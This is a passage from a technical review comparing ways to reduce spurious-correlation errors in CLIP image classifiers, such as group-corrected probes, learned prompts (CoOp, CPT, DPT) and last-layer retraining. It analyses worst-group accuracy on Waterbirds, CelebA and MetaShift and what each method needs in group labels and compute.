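| Projection, no size correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Size correction, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Both (PPA) | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
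| Size correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

True group labels would add only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and about half a point on the other two datasets. The projection helps most on CelebA, adding 21 points. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that an ordinary classifier's predictions can't balance the CelebA groups. PPA avoids that limit by also using the class names.

The second row is surprisingly good for a method that ignores group sizes, and the flawed step in the proof may explain why. If bird and background provide separate evidence, adding the scores cancels the background even without the correction. What remains is a fixed preference for the more common class. With the true Waterbirds counts, it is

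$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}498\times 184}{56\times 1{,}057}} \approx 3.3$$

to 1 in favour of landbirds on any background, instead of 62 to 1 on land. The same formula gives 1.6 to 1 in favour of dogs on MetaShift and 12 to 1 against blond hair on CelebA. The scores in the second row fall in the same order, from 86.2% to 54.4% to 29.4%.

With ViT-L/14, PPA scored 87.2% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 94.8% on MetaShift. It beat Group DRO with true group labels on CelebA and MetaShift, but on Waterbirds it was 3.6 points behind Group DRO and slightly behind CFR. With ResNet-50 on MetaShift, PPA beat the zero-shot classifier by 4.6 points, and none of JTT, AFR and CFR beat it. The 4.6 points are probably a difference of three photographs, since both scores match whole numbers of correct answers on the 65 outdoor cats in the test set. On Living-17 with ResNet-50, PPA scored 65.0%, below the 70.7%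 of Zhang and Ré's plain adapter.

PPA also works with learned prompts and with full fine-tuning of the encoder. Full fine-tuning of ResNet-50 gave 83.7% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 89.5% on MetaShift, so training the encoder brought no consistent gain over a linear probe. Zhu and colleagues caution that the projection depends on the text encoder having learned the classes, which it may not have done for diseases in X-rays.

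### Asking CLIP about the background

Someone who already knows the spurious attribute doesn't have to infer it from errors. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) presents Prompting for Robustness (PfR), in which a person describes the attribute in words and CLIP predicts its value zero-shot for every training image. PfR then groups the images by class label and predicted attribute, and trains a linear classifier on these groups with Group DRO.

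This works because CLIP recognises backgrounds much better than birds. On Waterbirds, its zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 59.4% for the bird but 90.6% for the background. At that rate, it would assign at least 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land to the right group, compared with 45 for PPA.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | PfR | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
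| CelebA | 54.8% | 82.5% | 88.1% | 90.8% |

PfR came within 3 points of Group DRO on both datasets. These scores may not be comparable with the ones above, because Setlur and colleagues list the encoder as ViT-L/16, a size that OpenAI did not release. They probably used the usual CelebA task of predicting hair colour, with sex as the spurious attribute, although they describe the reverse. CLIP predicted the spurious attribute with 99.2% accuracy, which is plausible for sex but far too high for hair colour.

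Their theory offers a reason for the difference between birds and backgrounds. If nearly all waterbirds in the pretraining data appear on water, the images captioned "waterbird" are almost the same as those captioned "water", and the text encoder learns nearly the same embedding for both captions. A prompt for the bird then works almost like a prompt for the background. In their simplified model, this pushes worst-group accuracy for the class below 50%, though their own result with CLIP is 59.4%.

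They also had GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, mark chest drains in 2,400 X-rays. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. PfR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6%, using features from a medical version of CLIP. GPT-4V's labels also defined the test groups, so its mistakes affect these scores.

### Newer ways of guessing

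Later methods try to reduce the need for group labels further or make better use of the guesses. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses no group labels, even for validation. It estimates how uncertain a classifier is about each image, then retrains the classifier's last layer, weighting images based on that uncertainty. With ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, the paper reports 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

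Their explanation is that the weights emphasise uncertain errors, but the printed formula never gives errors more weight than correct images. The correct ones get a weight of 1 and misclassified ones get K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is a sum that is never smaller than K. The Waterbirds score may not depend on the weights. The method retrains on half of the validation set with balanced classes, and LaBonte and colleagues got 92.6% from that alone. The CelebA score is better evidence for the weights, since class balancing alone reached only 73.7% there.

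*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training images in half by how much closer each image is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It then trains the encoder to work equally well on both halves. This is a coarse guess at the groups on Waterbirds, because each half has about 2,400 images and the 240 minority images can make up at most 10% of it. Finally, the method fits the last layer to validation images balanced by true group, as DFR does, and this step may account for much of its accuracy.

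Garg and colleagues keep the guessed groups in the finished classifier. Their network has an "easy" and a "hard" output for each class, which can split further, and the highest-scoring output determines the prediction. In the invented example above, this rule would give the optimal answer, "waterbird", but PPA's rule would not. Users can also see from the outputs which images the network handles as exceptions. It put 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men in hard branches.

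Another approach avoids guessing the groups. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained image-text model to direct a classifier's attention to a broader category that includes the classes, which could be "bird" for Waterbirds. This requires no group labels on the training images, but the image-text model must be able to find the object.

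## Learned prompts

Prompt learning leaves the image embeddings unchanged, like a linear probe, but CLIP's text encoder must produce every class embedding. The published results give little evidence that this restriction protects rare groups, even though it limits the forms the classifier can take to suit the training data. Learned prompts trained by ERM usually help on Waterbirds and do badly on CelebA, much like ordinary probes, and the choice of loss matters far more than the prompt.

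### How CoOp trains a prompt

CoOp (context optimization) comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. A written prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird" enters the text encoder as a sequence of word vectors. CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces the others with M trainable ones:

$$t_c = [V]_1\,[V]_2 \cdots [V]_M\,[\text{class } c].$$

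With ResNet-50, each vector has 512 numbers, so the usual 16 vectors give 8,192 trainable numbers, which start at small random values. At each step, the text encoder turns each class's prompt into a class embedding, and a cross-entropy loss compares these embeddings with the training images. The gradient passes back through the text encoder to the vectors, and only the vectors are updated.

In the standard version, all classes share the same vectors. Zhou and colleagues also tried separate vectors for each class. These helped on some tasks with very similar classes, but usually did worse than shared vectors with fewer than eight training images per class.

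Trained prompts are hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to each vector in a prompt trained on a pet dataset, they found "fluffy" and "paw", but the words together made no sense. Inspecting a Waterbirds prompt would probably not show whether it had come to mean something like "on a lake".

### A linear classifier with restricted weights

After training, the text encoder is needed only once, to compute the class embeddings. As with a written prompt, the result is a linear classifier on frozen image embeddings. It differs from a linear probe only in which weight values training can produce.

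The gradient shows how the restriction works. Let w_c be the embedding of class c and û that of an image, both scaled to length one, and let J_c be the matrix of derivatives of w_c with respect to the trainable vectors V. For an image of class y in a task with one other class y′, a step with learning rate η changes V by

$$\Delta V = \eta\,\frac{1-p_y}{\tau}\,\left(J_y - J_{y'}\right)^\top \hat u .$$

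A probe's weights would move along the embedding û, so they could pick up any cue in it. A shared prompt can pick up a cue only if some change in its vectors moves the two class embeddings apart in that cue's direction. It can probably pick up the background in Waterbirds easily, because the class names contain "water" and "land".

The restriction is also probably much weaker with two classes than with many. On ImageNet, a probe on ResNet-50 embeddings has about a million weights, while a shared prompt has 8,192 numbers for all 1,000 classes. On Waterbirds, the probe has 2,048 weights, a quarter as many as the prompt.

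### Does the restriction protect rare groups?

Learning a prompt helps on new kinds of images when there are many classes. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested them on sketches of the same classes. With ResNet-50, a prompt with four trainable vectors scored 34.7%, compared with 33.3% for zero-shot and 19.1% for a linear probe.

The restriction also helps when labels are wrong. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, randomly mislabeled some training images in several datasets. The table shows accuracy on 37 pet breeds.

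| Training | Correct labels | Half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe from random weights | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| Linear probe from the text embeddings | 81.5% | 44.2% |
| Prompt learning, class name also trained | 85.4% | 50.5% |
| Prompt learning, class name fixed | 87.9% | 73.1% |

Most of the protection comes from keeping the class names fixed. Initializing a probe with the text embeddings is not enough, because training can move it away from them. Wu and colleagues also found that mislabelled images contributed less to the gradient, relative to correctly labelled ones, with learned prompts than with a probe.

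This could help or harm rare groups. Like a mislabelled image, a waterbird in a forest contradicts the pattern in most of the training data, so a method that resists fitting mislabelled images may also resist fitting the waterbird. But the waterbird's label is right, and a fixed class name may keep the classifier focused on birds. Wu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy by group. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP classifiers built from text prompts resist spurious correlations better than linear classifiers trained on image embeddings. But those prompts were written by hand, so they could not have picked up a dataset's bias through training.

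Phan and colleagues combined the two problems by adding wrong labels to Waterbirds. With 20% of the labels wrong, a ResNet-50 probe and a learned prompt had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 70.4%. The prompt was 2 points ahead with 40% wrong and 7 points ahead with 60% wrong. The 7-point lead is hard to count as a success, because a classifier that learned nothing from the mostly wrong labels would also beat the probe.

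For data with correct labels, the best evidence comes from comparing CoOp with the zero-shot classifier. Zhu and colleagues, Phan and colleagues, and *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) report worst-group accuracy for both. Each cell gives the zero-shot accuracy first, then the accuracy with prompts trained by ERM.

| Dataset and encoder | Zhu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Phan and colleagues |
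|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 54.2% → 61.7% | 40.0% → 49.1% | 44.9% → 64.6% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 26.5% → 74.0% | 43.2% → 58.4% | 34.0% → 84.3% (336-pixel) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 55.0% → 35.0% | 62.7% → 32.2% | not tested |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 27.0% → 26.7% | 82.9% → 23.9% | not tested |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 86.2% → 75.4% | 84.6% → 83.1% | not tested |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 93.2% → 91.9% | 90.8% → 90.8% | not tested |

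With ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues' prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 20 on CelebA. The CelebA score of 35.0% means that 63 of the 180 blond men in the test set were classified correctly. Only their ViT-L/14 showed no clear loss on CelebA, and its zero-shot prompt was already poor.

The gain on Waterbirds doesn't hold for every model either. Jiang and colleagues found a 5-point loss with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a drop from 53.7% to 26.3% with ALIGN, a similar image-text model from Google.

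Their CoOp scores on Waterbirds are also much lower than those in the other two papers, possibly because of the temperature. They list it as 30, which presumably means that they multiply the cosines by 30, whereas a temperature of 0.01 multiplies them by 100. The smaller multiplier makes the gradients smaller, so their prompts may have had too little training.

On CelebA, the text encoder evidently doesn't stop a prompt from learning the training data's bias. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 prompt had an average accuracy of 94.8%, about the same as their ordinary probe. The resulting classifier fits the majority just as well but performs poorly on blond men.

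### The same prompts with a group correction

Zhu and colleagues also trained prompts with PPA, their method of guessing groups and correcting for group size. Since they trained linear probes the same way, their results help separate the effects of the prompt and the loss.

| Worst-group accuracy | Prompts, ERM | Prompts, PPA | Linear probe, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 61.7% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
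| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 74.0% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 26.7% | 85.6% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

With ResNet-50, PPA raised the prompts' worst-group accuracy by 21 points on Waterbirds and 55 on CelebA. The result was only about 1 point better with a probe than with a prompt. PPA lowered the prompts' average accuracy by 8.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.6 on CelebA.

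The prompts in the first two columns differ slightly. PPA learns separate vectors for each guessed group, so each class has two prompts, and the class's score is the sum of the two prompts' scores. Some of the gain could come from these extra vectors, but I doubt much does, because linear probes trained to predict groups did far worse on Waterbirds and CelebA without the size correction.

So the loss accounts for nearly all of the gain in worst-group accuracy. Learning a prompt produces a classifier about as good as a linear probe but takes more computation than training the probe.

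### Controllable Prompt Tuning

Controllable Prompt Tuning (CPT), by Phan and colleagues, uses true group labels. They object to Group DRO because it concentrates on the worst group, where a few outliers or wrong labels can dominate training. CPT tries to make the group losses equal while reducing them.

Each step begins with the loss ℓ_k of every group k and its gradient g_k. A softmax turns the losses into shares p_k that add up to one. The entropy of these shares,

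$$H = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

is highest when all the losses are equal. To raise it fastest, training would follow the combined gradient

$$d_{\text{ent}} = \sum_k p_k\left(\log p_k + H\right) g_k .$$

The invented losses from the Group DRO example show why CPT can't simply do this:

| Group | Loss | Share p | Weight in d_ent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 8.8% | −0.12 |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 21.6% | −0.09 |
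| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 58.8% | +0.33 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 10.7% | −0.12 |

A negative weight pushes a group's loss up. Three groups have negative weights here, including landbirds on water, on which the model already does badly. The entropy also does not distinguish losses that are equally low from losses that are equally high.

CPT therefore looks for a compromise:

1. Consider only directions d = Σ w_k g_k in which the weights w_k are at least zero and add up to one.
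2. Rule out any direction that would increase the loss of the worst group.
3. Rule out any direction that is worse for another group than d_ent would be.
4. Among the rest, take the one that agrees most with d_ent, and update the prompt.
5. Once the losses are nearly equal, give every group the same weight.

With four groups, steps 1 to 4 are a small linear programming problem. The "controllable" part is a vector c that multiplies the group losses before balancing. A group with a larger entry in c ends up with a lower loss. Each choice of c requires a separate training run, which is one reason for training only a prompt.

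CPT needs a group label for every training image, and Phan and colleagues also use labelled validation images to decide when to stop training. Waterbirds is the only dataset on which they tested it with CLIP. The last column gives results for applying the same balancing to CLIP's final layers instead of a prompt.

| Worst-group accuracy | Prompts, ERM | Prompts, Group DRO | Prompts, CPT | Final layers, CPT |
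|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 76.7% | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 67.2% | 74.0% | 78.9% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.2% | 85.5% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel | 84.3% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 92.9% |

CPT beat Group DRO by 1 to 5 points. Phan and colleagues describe Group DRO as training only on the current worst group at each step, while the original method of Sagawa and colleagues adjusts the group weights gradually. If their baseline works as described, it may be weaker than the original. Tuning the prompt and tuning the final layers worked about equally well overall, although with ResNet-50 the prompt has 8,192 trainable parameters and the final layers have 14.8 million.

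The choice of c involves a tradeoff between average and worst-group accuracy. When Phan and colleagues used a c that gave more weight to the two majority groups, the ViT-L/14 prompt's average accuracy rose 1.4 points to 97.0%, while its worst-group accuracy fell 1.7 points.

### Debiased Prompt Tuning

Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT), from Jiang and colleagues, needs no group labels, but someone has to name the spurious attribute. Like the method of Setlur and colleagues, it groups the training images by class label and CLIP's zero-shot prediction of the attribute.

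Training gives more weight to groups that are small or that the prompt classifies badly. If N_g is the size of group g and p̄_g is the average probability that its images get for the correct class, each image in the group gets the weight

$$\hat w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right].$$

DPT then rescales the weights so that every class has the same total weight. It recalculates the weights for each batch and moves the old ones 30% of the way towards the new ones, which keeps training stable.

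With η = 0, this is plain group balancing, which gives the 56 waterbirds on land and the 1,057 on water half of the waterbird weight each. Suppose the average probability is 0.5 for the group on land and 0.9 for the group on water. With η = 5, the group on land gets 88% of the waterbird weight. If the two probabilities later become equal, each group's share returns to half. Jiang and colleagues found that values of η from 5 to 10 worked well.

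| Worst-group accuracy | CoOp | DPT | Prompts, Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 49.1% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 83.1% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 58.4% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 23.9% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 90.8% | 93.8% | 92.8% |

DPT comes within 3 points of Group DRO in all six cases and beats it in three, without the group labels that Group DRO requires. As with PPA, the prompts are the same kind as CoOp's, so the improvement comes from the weighting.

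DPT needs good guesses about the groups, but not perfect ones. With ViT-L/14, CLIP's predictions of the background on Waterbirds were only 72.0% accurate in the group where they were worst, yet replacing them with the true groups raised DPT's worst-group accuracy by just 0.6 points, to 87.1%. With groups from K-means clustering, DPT's worst-group accuracy fell to 47.8%, lower than with ordinary CoOp.

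Clustering works much better on some datasets. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the clusters predicted a person's sex with at least 95.5% accuracy in every group. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter also used clusters on this dataset, so its guessed groups may have been close to the true ones.

### Few images, image-side prompts and groups of people

CoOp's main advantage is that it needs few training images, but a small sample may include none from a rare group. A random sample of 16 waterbirds from the Waterbirds training set has a 44% chance of including none on land, and a random sample of 16 blond people from CelebA has a 39% chance of including no men. Neither weighting nor balancing can help a group with no images. Setlur and colleagues found that under spurious correlations, models like CLIP do no better than ERM models when used zero-shot or with a few examples, and that larger models and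 more pretraining data don't change this.

Trainable vectors can also be added to the image encoder, but the image embeddings then change during training, so the result is no longer a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. Phan and colleagues added ten vectors to every layer of a ViT-B/16 that was not CLIP. ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.4% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA, while CPT gave 93.5% and 92.0%. Training a whole ResNet-50 with CPT's balancing gave 91.9% and 91.4%, so here too most of the gain came from the loss function.

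Other methods try to separate the object from its surroundings. *Decouple before Align* observes that an image usually contains more context than a class name, so matching the two can draw attention to the background. It therefore splits the image into foreground and background before matching them with text. In *DiMPLE*, Rahman, Yaqub and Mahapatra separate reliable from spurious features in both images and text. In *Amend to Alignment*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) criticize existing prompt methods for treating the two kinds of feature alike. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) adjusts the prompt at inference time to make the model ignore spurious features.

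The worst-group results for learned prompts on groups of people come from CelebA's hair-colour task. *BiasICL* (2025) offers related evidence from models that generate text about images and learn a task from examples in their input. The models' predictions were sensitive to how common each label was within a demographic group, even though no weights changed. This resembles what happens to blond men on CelebA.

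Jiang and colleagues suggest using DPT against bias related to age, gender and skin colour, where the attribute is known in advance. This would depend on CLIP recognising the attribute about equally well in every group. On CelebA, CLIP's predictions of sex were at least 95.8% accurate in every group with either encoder, but the researchers don't report a similar test for age or skin colour.

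## Group labels, access and compute each method needs

When the loss corrects for group imbalance, probes, prompts and adapters often reach similar worst-group accuracy, so the choice may depend on what each method requires. The table lists these requirements for a task with two classes and two attribute values, such as Waterbirds. "Settings" means that the method uses group labels on validation images to choose its settings or when to stop training. Parameter counts are for CLIP's ResNet-50 unless marked otherwise.

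| Method | Group labels, training | Group labels, validation | Attribute name | Access | Parameters trained | Cost after embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | no | choice of prompt | no | image and text embeddings | 0 | none |
| Corrected prompts | no | settings | yes | image and text embeddings | 0 | one matrix formula |
| Linear probe, ERM | no | settings | no | image embeddings | 2,048 | very low |
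| WiSE-FT on a probe | no | mixing weight | no | image and text embeddings | 2,048 | very low |
| Group DRO on a probe | yes | settings | no | image embeddings | 2,048 | very low |
| DFR | no | fitting and settings | no | image embeddings | about 1,000 | very low |
| JTT or AFR on a probe | no | settings | no | image embeddings | 2,048 per classifier | very low |
| PPA | no | settings | no | image and text embeddings | 4,096 | very low |
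| PfR | no | predicted groups can serve | yes | image and text embeddings | about 2,000 | very low |
| Contrastive adapter | no | settings | no | image and text embeddings | 263,424 | 30 minutes on one P100 |
| CFR | no | settings | no | final projection | 786,432 (ViT-L/14) | low |
| CLIP loss with spurious image loss | yes | settings | no | both final projections | at least 786,432 (ViT-L/14) | low |
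| CLIP loss with spurious language loss | no | settings | yes | both final projections | at least 786,432 (ViT-L/14) | low |
| CoOp | no | settings | no | image embeddings, text encoder | 8,192 | text encoder at every step |
| DPT | no | predicted groups can serve | yes | image embeddings, text encoder | 8,192 | text encoder at every step |
| CPT | yes | settings | no | image embeddings, text encoder | 8,192 | text encoder at every step |
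| LoRA | no | settings | no | whole image encoder | 12,288 per 768 × 768 matrix (rank 8) | image encoder at every step |
| Full fine-tuning, ERM | no | settings | no | whole image encoder | about 38 million | image encoder at every step |

With ResNet-50, PPA has 4,096 parameters, one for each of the embedding's 1,024 coordinates in each of four groups. Summing the parameters of the groups in each class leaves 2,048. The adapter has 263,424 parameters with ResNet-50 but 197,632 with ViT-L/14, whose embeddings are shorter. Percentages are less reliable than these counts. Zhang and Ré list the ViT adapter as 0.77% of the model, but that is its share of an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, while ViT-L/14 has roughly 300 million.

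### The cost of embedding and the cost of training

If the image encoder stays frozen, it has to process each image only once. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) reports 15.7 milliseconds per image for a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP processing one image at a time. At that speed, embedding all 11,788 Waterbirds images takes about 3 minutes, and all 202,599 CelebA images about 53 minutes. Batching should be faster. The CelebA training embeddings take up about 500 megabytes, so storage is rarely a problem.

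Zhang and Ré report that training a contrastive adapter for 100 epochs on stored ResNet-50 embeddings of Waterbirds takes about 30 minutes on one P100 GPU. That is slow for a two-layer network and 4,795 vectors, probably because the contrastive loss compares each anchor with up to 4,096 other embeddings. A probe doesn't make these comparisons, so it should train much faster. At 30 minutes per run, trying all nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay that they considered would take about four and a half hours, but the images would not need to be embedded again.

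Prompt learning can also use stored image embeddings, but Zhu and colleagues prefer probes because prompt learning must run the text encoder at every step. The extra compute depends on the number of classes and steps. With their CelebA settings, 100 epochs take about 31,800 steps, or about 63,600 text-encoder passes for two class prompts. That is fewer than the 162,770 image passes needed to embed the training set, although each prompt pass includes a backward pass. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same number of steps would need about 31.8 million prompt passes.

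Full fine-tuning sends every image through the image encoder in every epoch. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so one epoch takes about three times as much as embedding the training set once. Fifty epochs would take about 150 times as much, but shorter schedules are common. Wang and colleagues trained their *ProME* encoder on CelebA for the equivalent of about seven epochs, which would take about 21 times as much. LoRA trains far fewer parameters but still runs the whole encoder at every step, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its running time.

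### What "without group labels" leaves out

PPA needs no group labels for its training images, but Zhu and colleagues used group labels on validation images to choose the correction strength and stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy. Their abstract's phrase "without relying on group annotations" is therefore true only of the training images. Zhang and Ré also used worst-group validation accuracy to tune their adapter, and say so explicitly.

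This exception is large on Waterbirds, where the validation set contains 599 images from the two minority groups and the training set contains 240. For waterbirds on land, the counts are 133 and 56. A method "without group labels" can therefore choose its settings using more than twice as many minority images as it trains on, and these validation images have group labels. It can reuse them to compare up to 900 candidates, from nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay with up to 100 stopping points each.

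Papers differ in how they classify methods by the group labels they use. Zhu and colleagues list DFR among the methods that need group labels in the training set. Garg and colleagues put it with JTT because both use validation group labels. The most informative division is from Wang and colleagues, who separate the two because JTT uses these labels only to choose settings, while DFR also uses them to fit a classifier.

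A comparison can also use group labels for methods designed to work without them, as Park and colleagues did when they chose every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. This treats all methods alike, but the scores don't show how well the methods would perform for a user without group labels.

### Choosing a model without group labels

The most direct way to test the effect of group labels is to run the same method with and without them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) did this for POTER, which reweights training images using a reference set. Without group labels, the reference set was the whole validation set, and settings were chosen by average accuracy.

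Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, guesses the groups after training has finished, so there is no early stopping point to choose. Kumar perturbs each training image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. Predictions change much more often for minority images, because the network has fitted those images one by one instead of using a shared rule.

The table compares these results with those of JTT and last-layer retraining. "With labels" means that JTT uses the labels to choose settings by worst-group accuracy, POTER uses them to build the reference set and choose settings, and the other methods use them to balance the data.

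| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, no labels | Waterbirds, with labels | CelebA, no labels | CelebA, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| POTER | 89.3% | 90.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Kumar | 80.8% | 85.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Last-layer retraining on validation images | 92.6% | 92.4% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Last-layer retraining on held-out training images | 77.4% | 92.4% | 73.0% | 87.0% |

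The Waterbirds results in the second and fourth rows make group labels look less useful than they are. Each class in the validation set is half on land and half on water, so average accuracy on it penalises reliance on the background even without group labels. The description of POTER's result includes a similar caveat, that the validation data must represent the test data.

The last row, from the "free lunch" experiment of LaBonte and colleagues, gives a better estimate. They retrained on held-out training images, which were as imbalanced as the rest of the training set, and did no tuning. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 15 points lower than when they retrained on the validation set. Even the 77.4% is slightly optimistic, since it is the best result from four ways of splitting the data. On CelebA, where the validation set is as imbalanced as the training set, retraining on held-out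 training images or on the validation set made almost no difference.

XRM achieves a stronger result without group labels by inferring the groups and then applying Group DRO. Wang and colleagues list its published scores as 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR. Group labels may therefore not be essential, although these figures come from separate papers.

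The evidence for CLIP itself is thinner. With ResNet-50, fixing PPA's correction at its theoretical value of 1 lowered its score by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on MetaShift, and made no difference on CelebA, but Zhu and colleagues still used group labels to choose the stopping epoch. They had no validation set for BAR, a dataset of six actions, so they used the last epoch and a correction of 1. PPA scored 76.8% there with ResNet-50, compared with 74.4% for zero-shot and 54.9% for an ordinary probe. With ViT-L/14, it scored 91.5%, compared with 81.7% for zero-shot and 89.0% for the probe. PPA can evidently work without tuning, but the worst group appears to have only 82 test images, so the ResNet-50 gain over zero-shot amounts to two images.

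Ye and colleagues use worst-class accuracy to choose a model when they have no group labels. It can reveal that a classifier rarely predicts "blond", but it isn't sensitive to errors on blond men, the group that matters most on CelebA. They make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still have 94% accuracy on the blond class.

Group labels don't help much if the rare group has almost no images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a CelebA experiment in which selecting by validation accuracy led to a correction at the first layer, although correcting the sixth gave the best test accuracy. The study warns that a long search may find a model that gets two minority images right by chance. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both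 right, and among ten such independent models, the chance that at least one does is 94%.

### Using the same labels for training

Validation group labels can be used to fit a balanced last layer, as in DFR, and not only to choose settings. In Wang and colleagues' list, four methods use them only to choose settings: EIIL, JTT, *Correct-n-Contrast* and AFR. DFR beats these methods in seven of eight comparisons on Waterbirds and CelebA. The exception is *Correct-n-Contrast* on CelebA, which reaches 88.8% to DFR's 88.3%. All of these results come from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

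Zhang and Ré's experiments lack the comparison that would settle this for CLIP, because they fitted DFR to guessed groups. They had group labels for the validation images and used them to tune every method, so they could have fitted DFR to the true groups without any extra labels. Dai and Joshi did use true groups, and their DFR came within 1.5 points of PPA on CelebA with both a ResNet and a ViT. PPA may have an advantage because it learns from all 162,770 training images, whereas a balanced sample of the validation set has only 728.

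Which images have group labels also matters. Wang and colleagues kept their trained encoder fixed and fitted a balanced last layer to either training or validation images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images, compared with 87.6% and 89.4% on CelebA. They attribute the large gap on Waterbirds to having only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Part of the gap probably arises because the encoder had already adapted to the training images, which wouldn't happen with frozen CLIP.

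LaBonte and colleagues gave SELF and DFR the same number of group labels, which SELF used to choose settings and DFR used to fit the last layer. With 1% of the labels (6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA), SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR did. This is unsurprising on Waterbirds, since six images can't include two examples from each of the four groups. Somewhat larger sets may be enough for fitting. POTER reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images, 1.1 points below its result with the full set.

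### Wrong group labels

A small share of wrong labels can badly contaminate a rare group, because most of the errors come from the common one. Suppose an annotator gets the background wrong in 5% of Waterbirds images. About 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the right label, but about 53 of the 1,057 on water are mislabeled as on land. About half the images labeled as waterbirds on land then actually show water.

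The next table shows the effect of giving the two labelled groups of waterbirds equal weight in training. The last column is the total weight of waterbirds actually on water divided by the total weight of those actually on land.

| Wrong background labels | Share of the "land" group really on land | Water-to-land weight after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 84% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 50% | 3.0 |
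| 10% | 32% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 17% | 9.6 |

Without balancing, the ratio is 18.9, so balancing with labels that are 5% wrong removes most of the imbalance but still leaves a clear one. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that PPA tolerates random group labels on fewer than 10% of images. With two groups per class, a random label is right half the time, so fewer than 5% of all labels would be wrong.

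Wrong class labels are a different problem because they give the classifier the wrong target. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in POTER's reference set were wrong.

### Choosing a method for three users

PPA is a good first choice for a user who gets only image and text embeddings from a provider and has class labels for a training set, but no group labels. The user can set the correction to 1 and train for a fixed number of epochs. If the provider returns only image embeddings, PPA's projection step is impossible, but the user can still guess groups from an ordinary probe's errors and correct for the groups' sizes. With ResNet-50, leaving out the projection lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points on Waterbirds but by 21 on CelebA. A user with text embeddings but no labelled images can use corrected prompts if they know the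 spurious attribute.

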